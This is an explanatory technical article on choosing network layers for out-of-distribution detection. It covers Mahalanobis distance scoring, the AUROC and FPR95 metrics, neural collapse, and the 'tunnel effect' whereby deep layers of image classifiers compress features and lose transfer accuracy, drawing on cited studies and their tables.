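# Which network layer to use for out-of-distribution detection, and the tunnel effect

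## Scoring novelty from a network's internal features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same source and the same classes as the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. An ordinary classifier cannot decline an input, so it labels OOD inputs too. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie and labels it as a dish. The classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is OOD. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

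Many detectors use a network's internal features as well as, or instead of, its final output. They measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data and flag the input if the distance is large. A deep network computes features at dozens of layers, and the same input can be close to the training data at one layer and far from it at another.

### From an image to one vector per layer

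A neural network is a chain of computations called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, and outputs new numbers called features. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the features keep the layout of the picture. A layer outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, and each grid holds the strength of one learned pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a patch of fur, at every position in the image.

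ResNet-50, a convolutional network that Alain and Bengio (2016) examined in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a stack of 512 maps of 28 by 28 values partway through and a stack of 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values at the end. These stacks hold about 400,000 and 100,000 numbers respectively. Average pooling replaces each map with its mean, which reduces the stacks to vectors of 512 and 2,048 numbers but discards the position of each value. If a small mark on the image changes one cell of a 28 by 28 map, the mean changes by only 1/784 as much.

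A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and carries one vector per patch, called a token, through all its layers. The detector can average the tokens of a layer or take the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and that many transformers use to produce the final label. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses the average. Both methods give a single feature vector $z$ for each input at each layer.

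In most classifiers, the final hidden layer outputs a vector $z$, and the classifier then computes $Wz + b$, which has one entry per class. The largest entry determines the label, and the softmax function converts the entries into probabilities. The layer that outputs $z$ is the penultimate layer, and the hidden layers before it are intermediate layers. The trained network from which a detector takes its features is usually called the backbone.

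### Detection and transfer

Detection means deciding whether each input is new, using a score and a threshold, without having to identify what the new thing is. Transfer is how well a network's frozen features serve a new classification task, such as telling apart fifty species of bird after training on vehicles, where each input must be assigned to the right class.

The standard way to measure transfer is with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features of one layer. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. The probe at layer $\ell$ computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell)$ from the layer's features $z_\ell$, and training adjusts only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. This is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. If there is enough data to avoid overfitting, low accuracy therefore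 indicates a limitation of the features rather than a failure of training. A probe can be trained on the network's original classes or, to measure transfer, on the labels of a new dataset.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) presents the two errors side by side. Detection error is the share of OOD inputs that the detector labels ID. Transfer error, which the paper calls OOD generalization error, is the share of OOD inputs that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The paper's term can be confusing because "OOD generalization" elsewhere often means recognising the old classes when their appearance has changed.

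A layer that works well for detecting unfamiliar images may work poorly for telling new classes apart, and vice versa. If a layer sent every unfamiliar image to the same point, far from all training data, detection would be perfect, but a probe for new classes could only guess. If a layer kept fifty new species well separated but placed them all inside the region that the training images occupy, the probe would do well but a distance score would fail. Real layers lie somewhere between these extremes, so measuring transfer is not a substitute for measuring detection.

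### New classes, changed appearances

An input can be new because it belongs to a class that the training data did not contain (semantic shift) or because a familiar class has changed in appearance (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes. Its example of semantic shift is a bicycle that the system has no category for, and its example of covariate shift is a system running at night.

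Most image benchmarks count only new classes as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because the classifier should still recognise the dog. Yang and colleagues note that a medical model may have to reject anything that departs from its training data, whatever the label. For example, *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) describes networks trained to diagnose from chest X-rays that showed no support devices. It treats X-rays with pacemakers as OOD, even though the diagnostic task is the same.

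*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading detectors meant to find new classes rely heavily on changed appearance, so they raise false alarms on familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. In the same experiments, a simple model of low-level image statistics detected changed appearance almost perfectly. A good AUROC may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can find new classes if the benchmark's OOD images differ from the training images in appearance as well as class.

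Researchers also distinguish near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD data, which hardly resemble them at all. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues put other photographs of objects in the near group and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes, which makes similarity of meaning hard to judge, so there they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means roughly "hard for the detectors tested". Papers also classify some datasets differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as far-OOD for ImageNet, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as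 near-OOD.

### The Mahalanobis score

The distance most common in work on layer choice is the Mahalanobis score, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It requires no retraining of the network. One chooses a layer, passes the $N$ training inputs through the network, and collects their feature vectors $z_i$ with their labels $y_i$. For each class $c$, with $N_c$ training inputs, one computes the mean:

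$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

Then one computes a single covariance matrix for all classes together, from the deviations of each vector from its own class mean:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

This matrix records how widely, and in which directions, features spread within a class. The score of a new input with feature vector $z$ is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, with every direction rescaled by that spread:

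$$M(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

A large value means an unusual input, though Lee and colleagues negate the value, so in their version high values mean typical inputs. Setting the threshold requires only ID data. One scores held-out ID inputs and picks the value below which 95% of them fall, so the detector rejects about 5% of ID inputs. In one variant, Anthony and Kamnitsas estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class.

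Suppose a layer has two features and two classes, with class means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Within each class, the first feature has variance 0.25, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance from a point to a class mean is then the squared difference in the first feature divided by 0.25, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 1.

| Point | Squared distance to $(1,0)$ | Squared distance to $(-1,0)$ | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 6 |
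|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,4)$ | 0 + 16 = 16 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 16 | OOD |
| $(0,0)$ | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 | ID |

The threshold of 6 comes from assuming that each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In two dimensions, 95% of a class's own points then lie within a squared distance of $-2\ln 0.05 \approx 5.99$ of its mean. Taking the minimum over both classes lowers the exact threshold slightly, but it stays above 4. Real features are rarely Gaussian, so practitioners set the threshold using held-out data.

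A classifier built on the same two Gaussians, with both classes equally common, would be more confident at the more novel point. It gives each class 50% at $(0,0)$, halfway between the means, but gives the first class 99.97% at $(1,4)$. Its confidence depends only on the difference between the two distances, which is large at $(1,4)$. The distance score identifies that point as novel because it keeps the absolute distance.

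### How to grade a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input is scored as more typical than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs have distances 1, 3 and 5 and two OOD inputs have distances 4 and 9. The ID input has the smaller distance in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel also point out that it avoids a problem with accuracy, which can be high even for a detector that always picks the more common group.

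A deployed detector needs a threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at one. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD inputs at that threshold. Lee and colleagues tested a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD set. The Mahalanobis score on the final features alone had an AUROC of 93.9% but an FPR95 of 45.5%. That was still better than the 67.5% FPR95 of a detector using the highest softmax probability.

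FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but papers differ on which group counts as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID inputs as positive, while its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5*, treats OOD inputs as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC as long as the sign of the score is flipped too. It could affect FPR95, because the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted generally differs from the share of ID inputs rejected when 95% of OOD inputs are detected. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD inputs as positive but sets the threshold so that 95% of ID data is correctly classified, so knowing which group is labeled positive isn't enough to tell which rate a paper reports.

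### Why the penultimate layer became the default

The penultimate layer is partly a convenient choice, because it already supplies one vector of moderate size. Training also pushes the classes apart most directly there, since the final linear classifier has to separate them. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes for ImageNet's own classes along ResNet-50, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

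Lee and colleagues added a mathematical argument, which assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The probability of class $c$ given $z$ is then proportional to $\pi_c\exp(-\tfrac12 d_c^2)$, where $\pi_c$ is the frequency of the class and $d_c^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to $\mu_c$. Expanding $d_c^2$ produces a term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ that is the same for every class and cancels. The remaining exponent is linear in $z$, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and offset $-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\ln\pi_c$, which is the form of a softmax classifier.

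Gaussian classes imply a softmax classifier, but the converse does not hold, because a softmax classifier can work well on features that are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. In support, they showed that assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The argument also applies only to the layer on which the softmax acts, so for intermediate layers the formula is reasonable but lacks that derivation.

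Neural collapse gave the penultimate layer a further appeal. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training set, and followed the last-layer features across three network designs and seven datasets. Four things happened together:

- The features of each class contracted towards their mean.
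- The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and as far apart in angle as they could go. The cosine between any two of $C$ means approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
- The weights of the final classifier lined up with the class means.
- The classifier's decision came to coincide with choosing the nearest class mean.

A distance score may not work well even when the training images form tight, well-spaced clusters, because those clusters don't show where the network will place an unfamiliar image.

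Researchers have questioned the default use of final-layer features since the score was introduced. In a DenseNet (another convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier blocks often detected OOD images better than the final ones, so they combined scores from several layers. Krumpl and colleagues observe that most detectors applied to already trained networks still use features from a single layer, although the most informative layer varies strongly with the training data and the kind of novelty.

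The two-class example shows how the penultimate layer could fail. The second feature doesn't help separate the classes, since both means are zero there, so a later layer could set it to zero for every input without reducing the classifier's accuracy. The point $(1,4)$ would then map to $(1,0)$, the mean of the first class. Its distance would be zero, and no threshold could flag it as novel. Which layer to score therefore depends on what trained networks discard and at what depth they start discarding it.

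## The tunnel effect: how deep layers compress their input

In many image classifiers, the later layers discard information about the input while adding very little accuracy on the training classes. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) named this pattern in *The Tunnel Effect*. They hypothesize that a sufficiently large network splits during training into two consecutive groups of layers. The first group, the extractor, builds features from which a linear classifier can separate the classes. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress those features, which makes them less useful for new tasks. They consider most modern networks large enough to split this way.

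### Where the tunnel starts

Masarczyk and colleagues tested three network designs. The simplest was the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next. VGG-19 is a plain stack of 16 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. ResNet-34 is also convolutional but has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so information can bypass the block. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and CINIC-10, which has ten classes and combines CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet photographs. All images measured 32 by 32 pixels.

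After training, each network was frozen and a linear probe was fitted at every layer, using the network's own classes. The paper defines the start of the tunnel as the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. For example, if a network classifies 90% of test images correctly, its tunnel starts at the first layer where a probe gets 85.5% right. The paper also reports the result for a stricter threshold of 98%.

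| Network | Layers | Training data | Tunnel start at 95% | Tunnel start at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 gets within 2% of its final accuracy by layer 7, so the other twelve layers add almost no accuracy. The boundary is much less sharp in ResNet-34, where the stricter threshold moves it by nine layers. The paper also reports the ResNet-34 boundary on CIFAR-10 inconsistently, as layer 19, 20 or 21. It is safer to treat the tunnel's start as a region than as an exact layer, at least in ResNets.

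Two further experiments support the claim that ordinary classification doesn't need the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues trained shortened versions of VGG-19 from scratch and found similar accuracy until the network became shorter than the original extractor. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, removed the later layers partway through training. They couldn't use the 95% rule, which requires the accuracy of a fully trained network, so they tracked the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at each layer, using 5% of the training images. They labelled a layer as part of the extractor if its ratio had risen since the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and as part of the tunnel if it had fallen. Once no label had changed for 15 epochs, they replaced the tunnel with a small classifier and continued training. The reduced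 MLPs, VGGs and ResNets were about as accurate as the full networks.

### What happens inside the tunnel

The main measure of compression is numerical rank, the number of directions in which a layer's features vary appreciably. Masarczyk and colleagues computed it by counting the singular values of the features' covariance matrix that were larger than one thousandth of the largest. Each singular value is the variance along one direction. If a layer has variances of 50, 8, 0.2 and 0.04 along its four directions, the cutoff is 0.05 and the numerical rank is 3.

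A thousandth of the variance corresponds to about 3% of the standard deviation, so the features may still vary slightly along the directions left out of the count. The Mahalanobis score can respond to these directions because it divides by the variance.

In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank peaks at several thousand and then drops steeply through the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. We would expect a rank near ten if the features retained little besides the class. If every image's features equalled its class mean, a $C$-class dataset would occupy only $C$ points, which vary along at most $C-1$ directions around their common centre. ResNet-34 follows this pattern less closely. Its rank stays higher and jumps at layer 29, where the network's second-to-last stage ends. Removing the skip connections eliminated the jump.

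They also measured how the classes move relative to each other. With $N_c$ images in class $c$, features $z_i$ and class means $\mu_c$, the within-class and between-class variances are:

$$V_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_c\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\lVert z_i-\mu_c\rVert^2,\qquad V_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2$$

Within-class variance shrinks and between-class variance grows through the tunnel of VGG-19. A change in the overall scale of the features can't explain this, because it would multiply both variances by the same factor. The paper describes "inter-class" variation as decreasing, but this must mean variation within classes, because the same sentence describes clusters contracting towards their centres and the next describes the distance between the centres growing.

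Successive tunnel layers also produce similar features, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). This index equals 1 when two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and uniform rescaling. In an MLP with 12 hidden layers, the features changed a great deal across the early layers but stayed similar throughout the tunnel, so the compression happens in many small steps.

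### Compression appears almost at once

The rank of the deeper layers collapses near the start of training. Masarczyk and colleagues tracked every layer of VGG-19 through its first 75 weight updates on CIFAR-10, which covered less than a fifth of the first of 160 passes through the training set. Within those updates, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes, and it stayed low until the end of training. The rank of the earlier layers tended to rise during training, and the depth at which layers began to lose rank instead of gaining it matched the start of the tunnel.

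The extractor and the tunnel also differ in how much their weights change during training. In checkpoints saved every ten epochs, the tunnel's weights changed much less than the extractor's. These small changes still matter to the finished network, because resetting the tunnel's layers to their values from before training significantly reduced performance. Yet a shorter network trained without those layers does just as well. The reset probably does harm because the features still have to pass through the reset layers, and the final classifier's weights fit the output of the trained ones. The paper leaves open how the low rank, the weight changes and the separability of the classes are connected.

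Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10, then continued training it on the other five. They saved the extractor and tunnel after each stage, then swapped the tunnels. The first extractor reached 92.5% accuracy on the first five classes with the second tunnel, compared with 92.0% with its own. The second extractor's accuracy on the second five classes fell by only 0.2 percentage points when it used the first tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel compresses in a way that doesn't depend on the task. The evidence is limited, because the second tunnel started from the weights of the first, and tunnels from two independent training runs might not be interchangeable. When the two tasks had different numbers of classes, a tunnel trained on the task with more classes worked for both, but one trained on the task with fewer classes did poorly on the other.

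### The transfer test

To find out what is lost in the compression, Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and fitted new probes at every layer on ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel. Accuracy then fell through the tunnel, closely following the numerical rank. In ResNet-34, accuracy recovered briefly at layer 29, where the rank also jumped.

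The accuracy of probes on VGG-19 also started falling around layer 7 with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and with other datasets. The drop was smallest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. This fits the hypothesis, since a tunnel that keeps only what separates the training classes should still work for a dataset with nearly the same classes. The accuracy curves in this comparison are normalized, so they show where accuracy falls but not how much is lost in absolute terms. Every image was also shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and some of the datasets originally had much larger images.

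In the experiment with exchanged parts, the network had largely forgotten the first five classes after the second stage of training. A new linear classifier trained on first-stage data to recover them reached 56.1% accuracy when placed after the second extractor and the first tunnel, and 74.4% when placed directly on the second extractor. The extractor's output still contained information about the old classes that a linear classifier could no longer access after the tunnel.

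Each layer computes its features only from the previous layer's output, so if a layer maps two new classes to the same point, no later layer can separate them. Compression is therefore a plausible cause of the falling transfer accuracy. Rank and accuracy decline together, but this correlation doesn't establish causation, since many other properties of the features also change with depth.

None of the experiments in *The Tunnel Effect* measured OOD detection. What the paper calls "out-of-distribution performance" is transfer accuracy.

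The shift towards earlier layers also appears in large pretrained networks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the best layer for probing a transformer is earlier when the new data differ more from the pretraining data. The paper describes this as consistent with the tunnel effect, but notes that the research on that effect mostly concerned networks trained for a single task.

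### Neural collapse before the last layer

The tunnel's geometry resembles neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described at the last hidden layer. Two studies from 2023 looked for the collapse in earlier layers.

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, compared the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ of each layer with the total covariance $\Sigma_T$, which is the sum of the within-class and between-class parts. They counted a layer as collapsed in this respect if

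$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)}<0.2,$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances of all features. The condition is weaker than the original one, under which within-class variation vanishes.

The two-feature example from the previous section shows what the threshold means. The class means were $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the within-class variances were 0.25 and 1. The within-class trace is 1.25 and the between-class trace is 1, so the ratio is 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56. If a later layer sets the second feature to zero, the ratio becomes 0.25/1.25, or exactly 0.2. If a further layer halves the spread of the first feature around each mean, the ratio falls to about 0.06.

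Rangamani and colleagues trained MLPs, convolutional networks and ResNets on the small image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In networks whose last layer showed neural collapse, they found that every layer after a certain earlier one had collapsed too. From that depth on, assigning each image to the nearest class mean gave the same answers as the whole network. The angles between class means approached equality only in the deepest layers and were still uneven in some of the earlier collapsed layers.

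Measurements of the weights suggest how the layers maintain this arrangement. In the collapsed layers, the directions that the weight matrix amplifies most line up with those along which the class means differ. In the MLPs and ResNets, the matrix strongly amplifies about as many directions as there are classes, all by nearly the same factor. These layers therefore amplify differences between classes almost evenly, and other variation shrinks relative to them. The pattern was weaker in the plain convolutional networks.

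Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found a somewhat different progression across the layers of a six-layer MLP, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Within-class variability fell through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening through all the layers. In the VGG-19 of *The Tunnel Effect*, the classes continued to contract inside the tunnel. Some of the disagreement may come from the different measures, since Parker and colleagues used within-class variation relative to between-class variation, while *The Tunnel Effect* used raw squared distances. Parker and colleagues also used shallower networks. On CIFAR-100 they found no significant decrease in within-class variability over training, so the contraction may not extend to harder datasets with many classes.

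Both studies of intermediate collapse describe how networks arrange their training classes, but neither measured transfer or OOD detection. They also don't explain why the tunnel forms so early in training. Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse after networks had stopped making training errors, whereas the rank of the tunnel layers in VGG-19 collapsed within 75 updates.

### The softmax explanation

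Masarczyk (2025), in *Data representations in non-stationary optimization*, his doctoral thesis, acknowledges that the 2023 paper lacked a formal understanding of why and when tunnels emerge. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, proposed an explanation based on the softmax function. For final-layer outputs, or logits, $e_1,\dots,e_C$ and a temperature $T$, it gives class $c$ the probability

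$$p_c=\frac{\exp(e_c/T)}{\sum_k\exp(e_k/T)}.$$

Raising $T$ has the same effect as shrinking all the logits. When the logits are small or the temperature is high, all classes receive nearly the same probability, and the loss can fall only if the logits grow. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The logits for all images form a matrix $M=WA$, where $W$ holds the last layer's weights and $A$ the features entering it. Its norm grows when the entries of $W$ and $A$ grow. It also grows when the directions that $W$ amplifies most line up with the directions in which $A$ is largest.
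2. In networks with small initial logits, this alignment forms early in training and at several layers at once, so the amplification multiplies from layer to layer.
3. At first only the single strongest direction aligns, and a few others follow. These few grow exponentially with depth and dwarf the rest, so the numerical rank falls.
4. The gradient for a layer's weights can't have a higher rank than the features entering the layer. Once the features have collapsed, updates can change the weights along only a few directions, and the network has difficulty recovering.

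The third step can take effect within a few layers. Suppose two directions start with equal variance, and each layer doubles the features along one and leaves the other unchanged. Ignoring the nonlinear steps between layers, the variances differ by a factor of $4^5=1{,}024$ after five layers. The weaker direction then has less than one thousandth of the stronger one's variance, which puts it below the cutoff for counting towards the rank used in *The Tunnel Effect*.

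A network can still classify well after such a collapse because the softmax can turn low-rank logits into full-rank probabilities. Masarczyk and colleagues proved that logits of rank 2 are in principle enough for any number of classes. For example, suppose ten classes are placed at equal intervals on a circle, and an image's logit for each class is 30 times the cosine of the angle between that class and the correct one. The correct class gets a logit of 30 and its two neighbours get about 24.3, which gives the correct class a probability of about 99.4%. In trained networks, the rank of the logits stays far above 2, but in some it is well below the $C-1$ that neural collapse predicts. Masarczyk and colleagues call this tendency rank-deficit bias.

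They tested the explanation by training the same networks with ordinary and with reduced logits, and compared three quantities: the depth, as a share of all layers, at which a probe reaches 99% of the final accuracy; the normalized drop in transfer accuracy from the best layer to the last; and the rank of the logits. In the table, each arrow points from the value for ordinary training to the value for reduced logits.

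| Network and training data | Depth needed | Transfer drop | Rank of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% → 67% | 29% → 54% | 9 → 9 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 100% → 68% | 16% → 51% | 99 → 72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 100% → 78% | 5% → 22% | 947 → 128 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 58% → 58% | 58% → 53% | 73 → 45 |

This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation because the experiment changed the size of the logits deliberately, and the ResNets then developed longer tunnels and lost more transfer accuracy. The rank of the logits can't fully explain the result, though, because in ResNet-18 it stayed at 9 while the transfer drop nearly doubled. The networks with reduced logits did better at OOD detection, which the paper measured with a detector called NECO.

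Ordinary training had already compressed VGG-19's representations, and making its logits smaller changed little except their rank. The paper attributes this to VGG-19's initial logits, which are orders of magnitude smaller than those of ResNets. Raising them by training at a low temperature weakened the collapse or moved it to deeper layers. But VGG-19 and ResNet-18 still learned different solutions when their initial logits had the same norm, so logit size does not explain all the differences between architectures.

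The tunnel effect also differs from neural collapse in its timing and end state. The rank fell early in training, most of the networks never reached perfect training accuracy, and none met all the conditions of neural collapse at once.

By the 99% criterion, the ordinarily trained ResNets had no tunnel, since only their last layer reached the threshold. This agrees with Alain and Bengio's results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the probes' error kept falling almost to the end of the network. *The Tunnel Effect* used looser thresholds and reported a short tunnel in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, starting at layer 29 or 30 of 34. Masarczyk concludes in his thesis that the tunnel effect is not universal, and that depth, width, initialization and normalization influence whether a tunnel forms.

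## How training data and architecture change the tunnel

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk and colleagues varied network size and the number of training classes to see how each affects the boundary between extractor and tunnel. They concluded that a network uses a roughly fixed number of layers for a given task, and that any further layers become part of the tunnel. Later experiments with larger images and more classes produced some networks with almost no tunnel. These studies all measured transfer with linear probes, and none of the results below measure out-of-distribution detection.

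### Depth, width and number of classes

Masarczyk and colleagues trained MLPs with 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers on CIFAR-10. The tunnel started at the fourth layer in all of them, so extra depth lengthened only the tunnel. They then changed the width of convolutional networks, using a quarter or twice the original number of feature maps in every layer. The table gives the layer at which the tunnel started, using the 95% threshold.

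| Network | Quarter width | Normal width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

The paper concludes that wider layers shorten the extractor, except in ResNet-34. In the other three networks, the effect is small and appears only between quarter and normal width. Doubling the normal width did not change the extractor's length.

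The tunnel effect paper varied the number of classes by training networks on 30%, 50% or all of the classes in each dataset, with the same number of weight updates. Using all the classes instead of 30% moved the start of VGG-19's tunnel one layer deeper on each dataset, and the start of ResNet-34's tunnel two layers deeper on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100 and eight on CINIC-10. A shift of one layer is weak evidence, since the tunnel of the fully trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 starts at layer 8 in one of the paper's tables and layer 9 in another. The contrast between datasets is clearer, with ResNet-34's tunnel starting about ten layers later on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have 50,000 training images of the same size. Networks trained on fewer CIFAR-100 classes also started losing transfer accuracy at an earlier layer.

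Skip connections appear to weaken the tunnel without preventing it. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed them from ResNets, accuracy on the training classes levelled off two layers earlier and transfer accuracy fell more steeply.

### Measuring the strength of a tunnel

These experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels and at most a hundred classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the tunnel effect extends to larger images, more varied training and vision transformers (ViTs). Of their 64 networks, 52 were trained on all or part of ImageNet-100 (a hundred-class subset of ImageNet-1K), eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. The networks were ResNets, small ViTs and VGGm, a modified VGG that replaces two of the fully connected layers with average pooling.

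They fitted 8,604 linear probes across the layers of these networks. Each network was probed on its own classes and on eight OOD datasets, which included images of birds, flowers, aircraft, pets and artistic renditions of objects. For the convolutional networks, the input to each probe was four averages per feature map, one from each quarter, which preserved a little information about position.

The study's main measure is the percentage of OOD performance retained. If $a_m$ is the highest probe accuracy at any layer and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the penultimate layer, the percentage is

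$$r = 100\times\frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

Suppose probes for bird species peak at 60% accuracy at layer 9 of a network and fall to 45% at the penultimate layer. The network retains 75% of its best transfer accuracy, so $r$ is 75%, and the tunnel starts at layer 9. If the penultimate layer is the best one, $r$ is 100% and there is no tunnel.

This definition can give a very different boundary from the earlier rule, which used only accuracy on the training classes. In a 17-layer VGGm trained on small images, the probe for the training classes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 14, but transfer accuracy had been falling since layer 9.

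Harun and colleagues averaged $r$ over the eight datasets and sorted the networks into four groups:

| Tunnel | Performance retained | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | below 80% | 39 |
| Medium | 80% to 90% | 13 |
| Weak | 90% to 95% | 8 |
| Negligible | 95% or more | 4 |

The four networks with negligible tunnels show that the effect is not universal. The counts don't show how common tunnels are in practice, because the mix of networks reflects the design of the experiment. Forty of the 64 networks were trained on 32 by 32 pixel images, and half were trained without image augmentation (random changes to the training images).

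### Results of the paired comparisons

Harun and colleagues compared pairs of networks that were meant to differ in only one variable. The percentages are averages of performance retained.

| Change | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and horizontal flips | 256 | 64.26% | 78.41% |
| Images of 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32 | 48 | 68.63% | 78.37% |
| CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 16 | 35.81% | 73.42% |
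| Removing early pooling from VGGm | 32 | 64.85% | 84.40% |
| VGGm-17 instead of VGGm-11 | 48 | 89.19% | 69.41% |
| ResNet-18 instead of VGGm-17 | 64 | 76.74% | 66.66% |
| ResNet-34 instead of VGGm-11 | 32 | 87.22% | 62.78% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. However, each pair compares two networks on one OOD dataset, so two networks tested on eight datasets contribute eight pairs. The 48 pairs for image size come from only six pairs of networks. Results from the same network are unlikely to be independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

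### Classes matter more than images

More classes usually come with more images, so Harun and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained VGGm-11 on 10,000 images from ImageNet-100, divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes. In other runs, they kept all 100 classes and varied the number of images per class.

| Classes | Images per class | Performance retained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 29.61% |
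| 50 | 200 | 68.72% |
| 100 | 100 | 79.57% |
| 100 | 200 | 74.28% |
| 100 | 500 | 78.04% |
| 100 | 700 | 77.19% |

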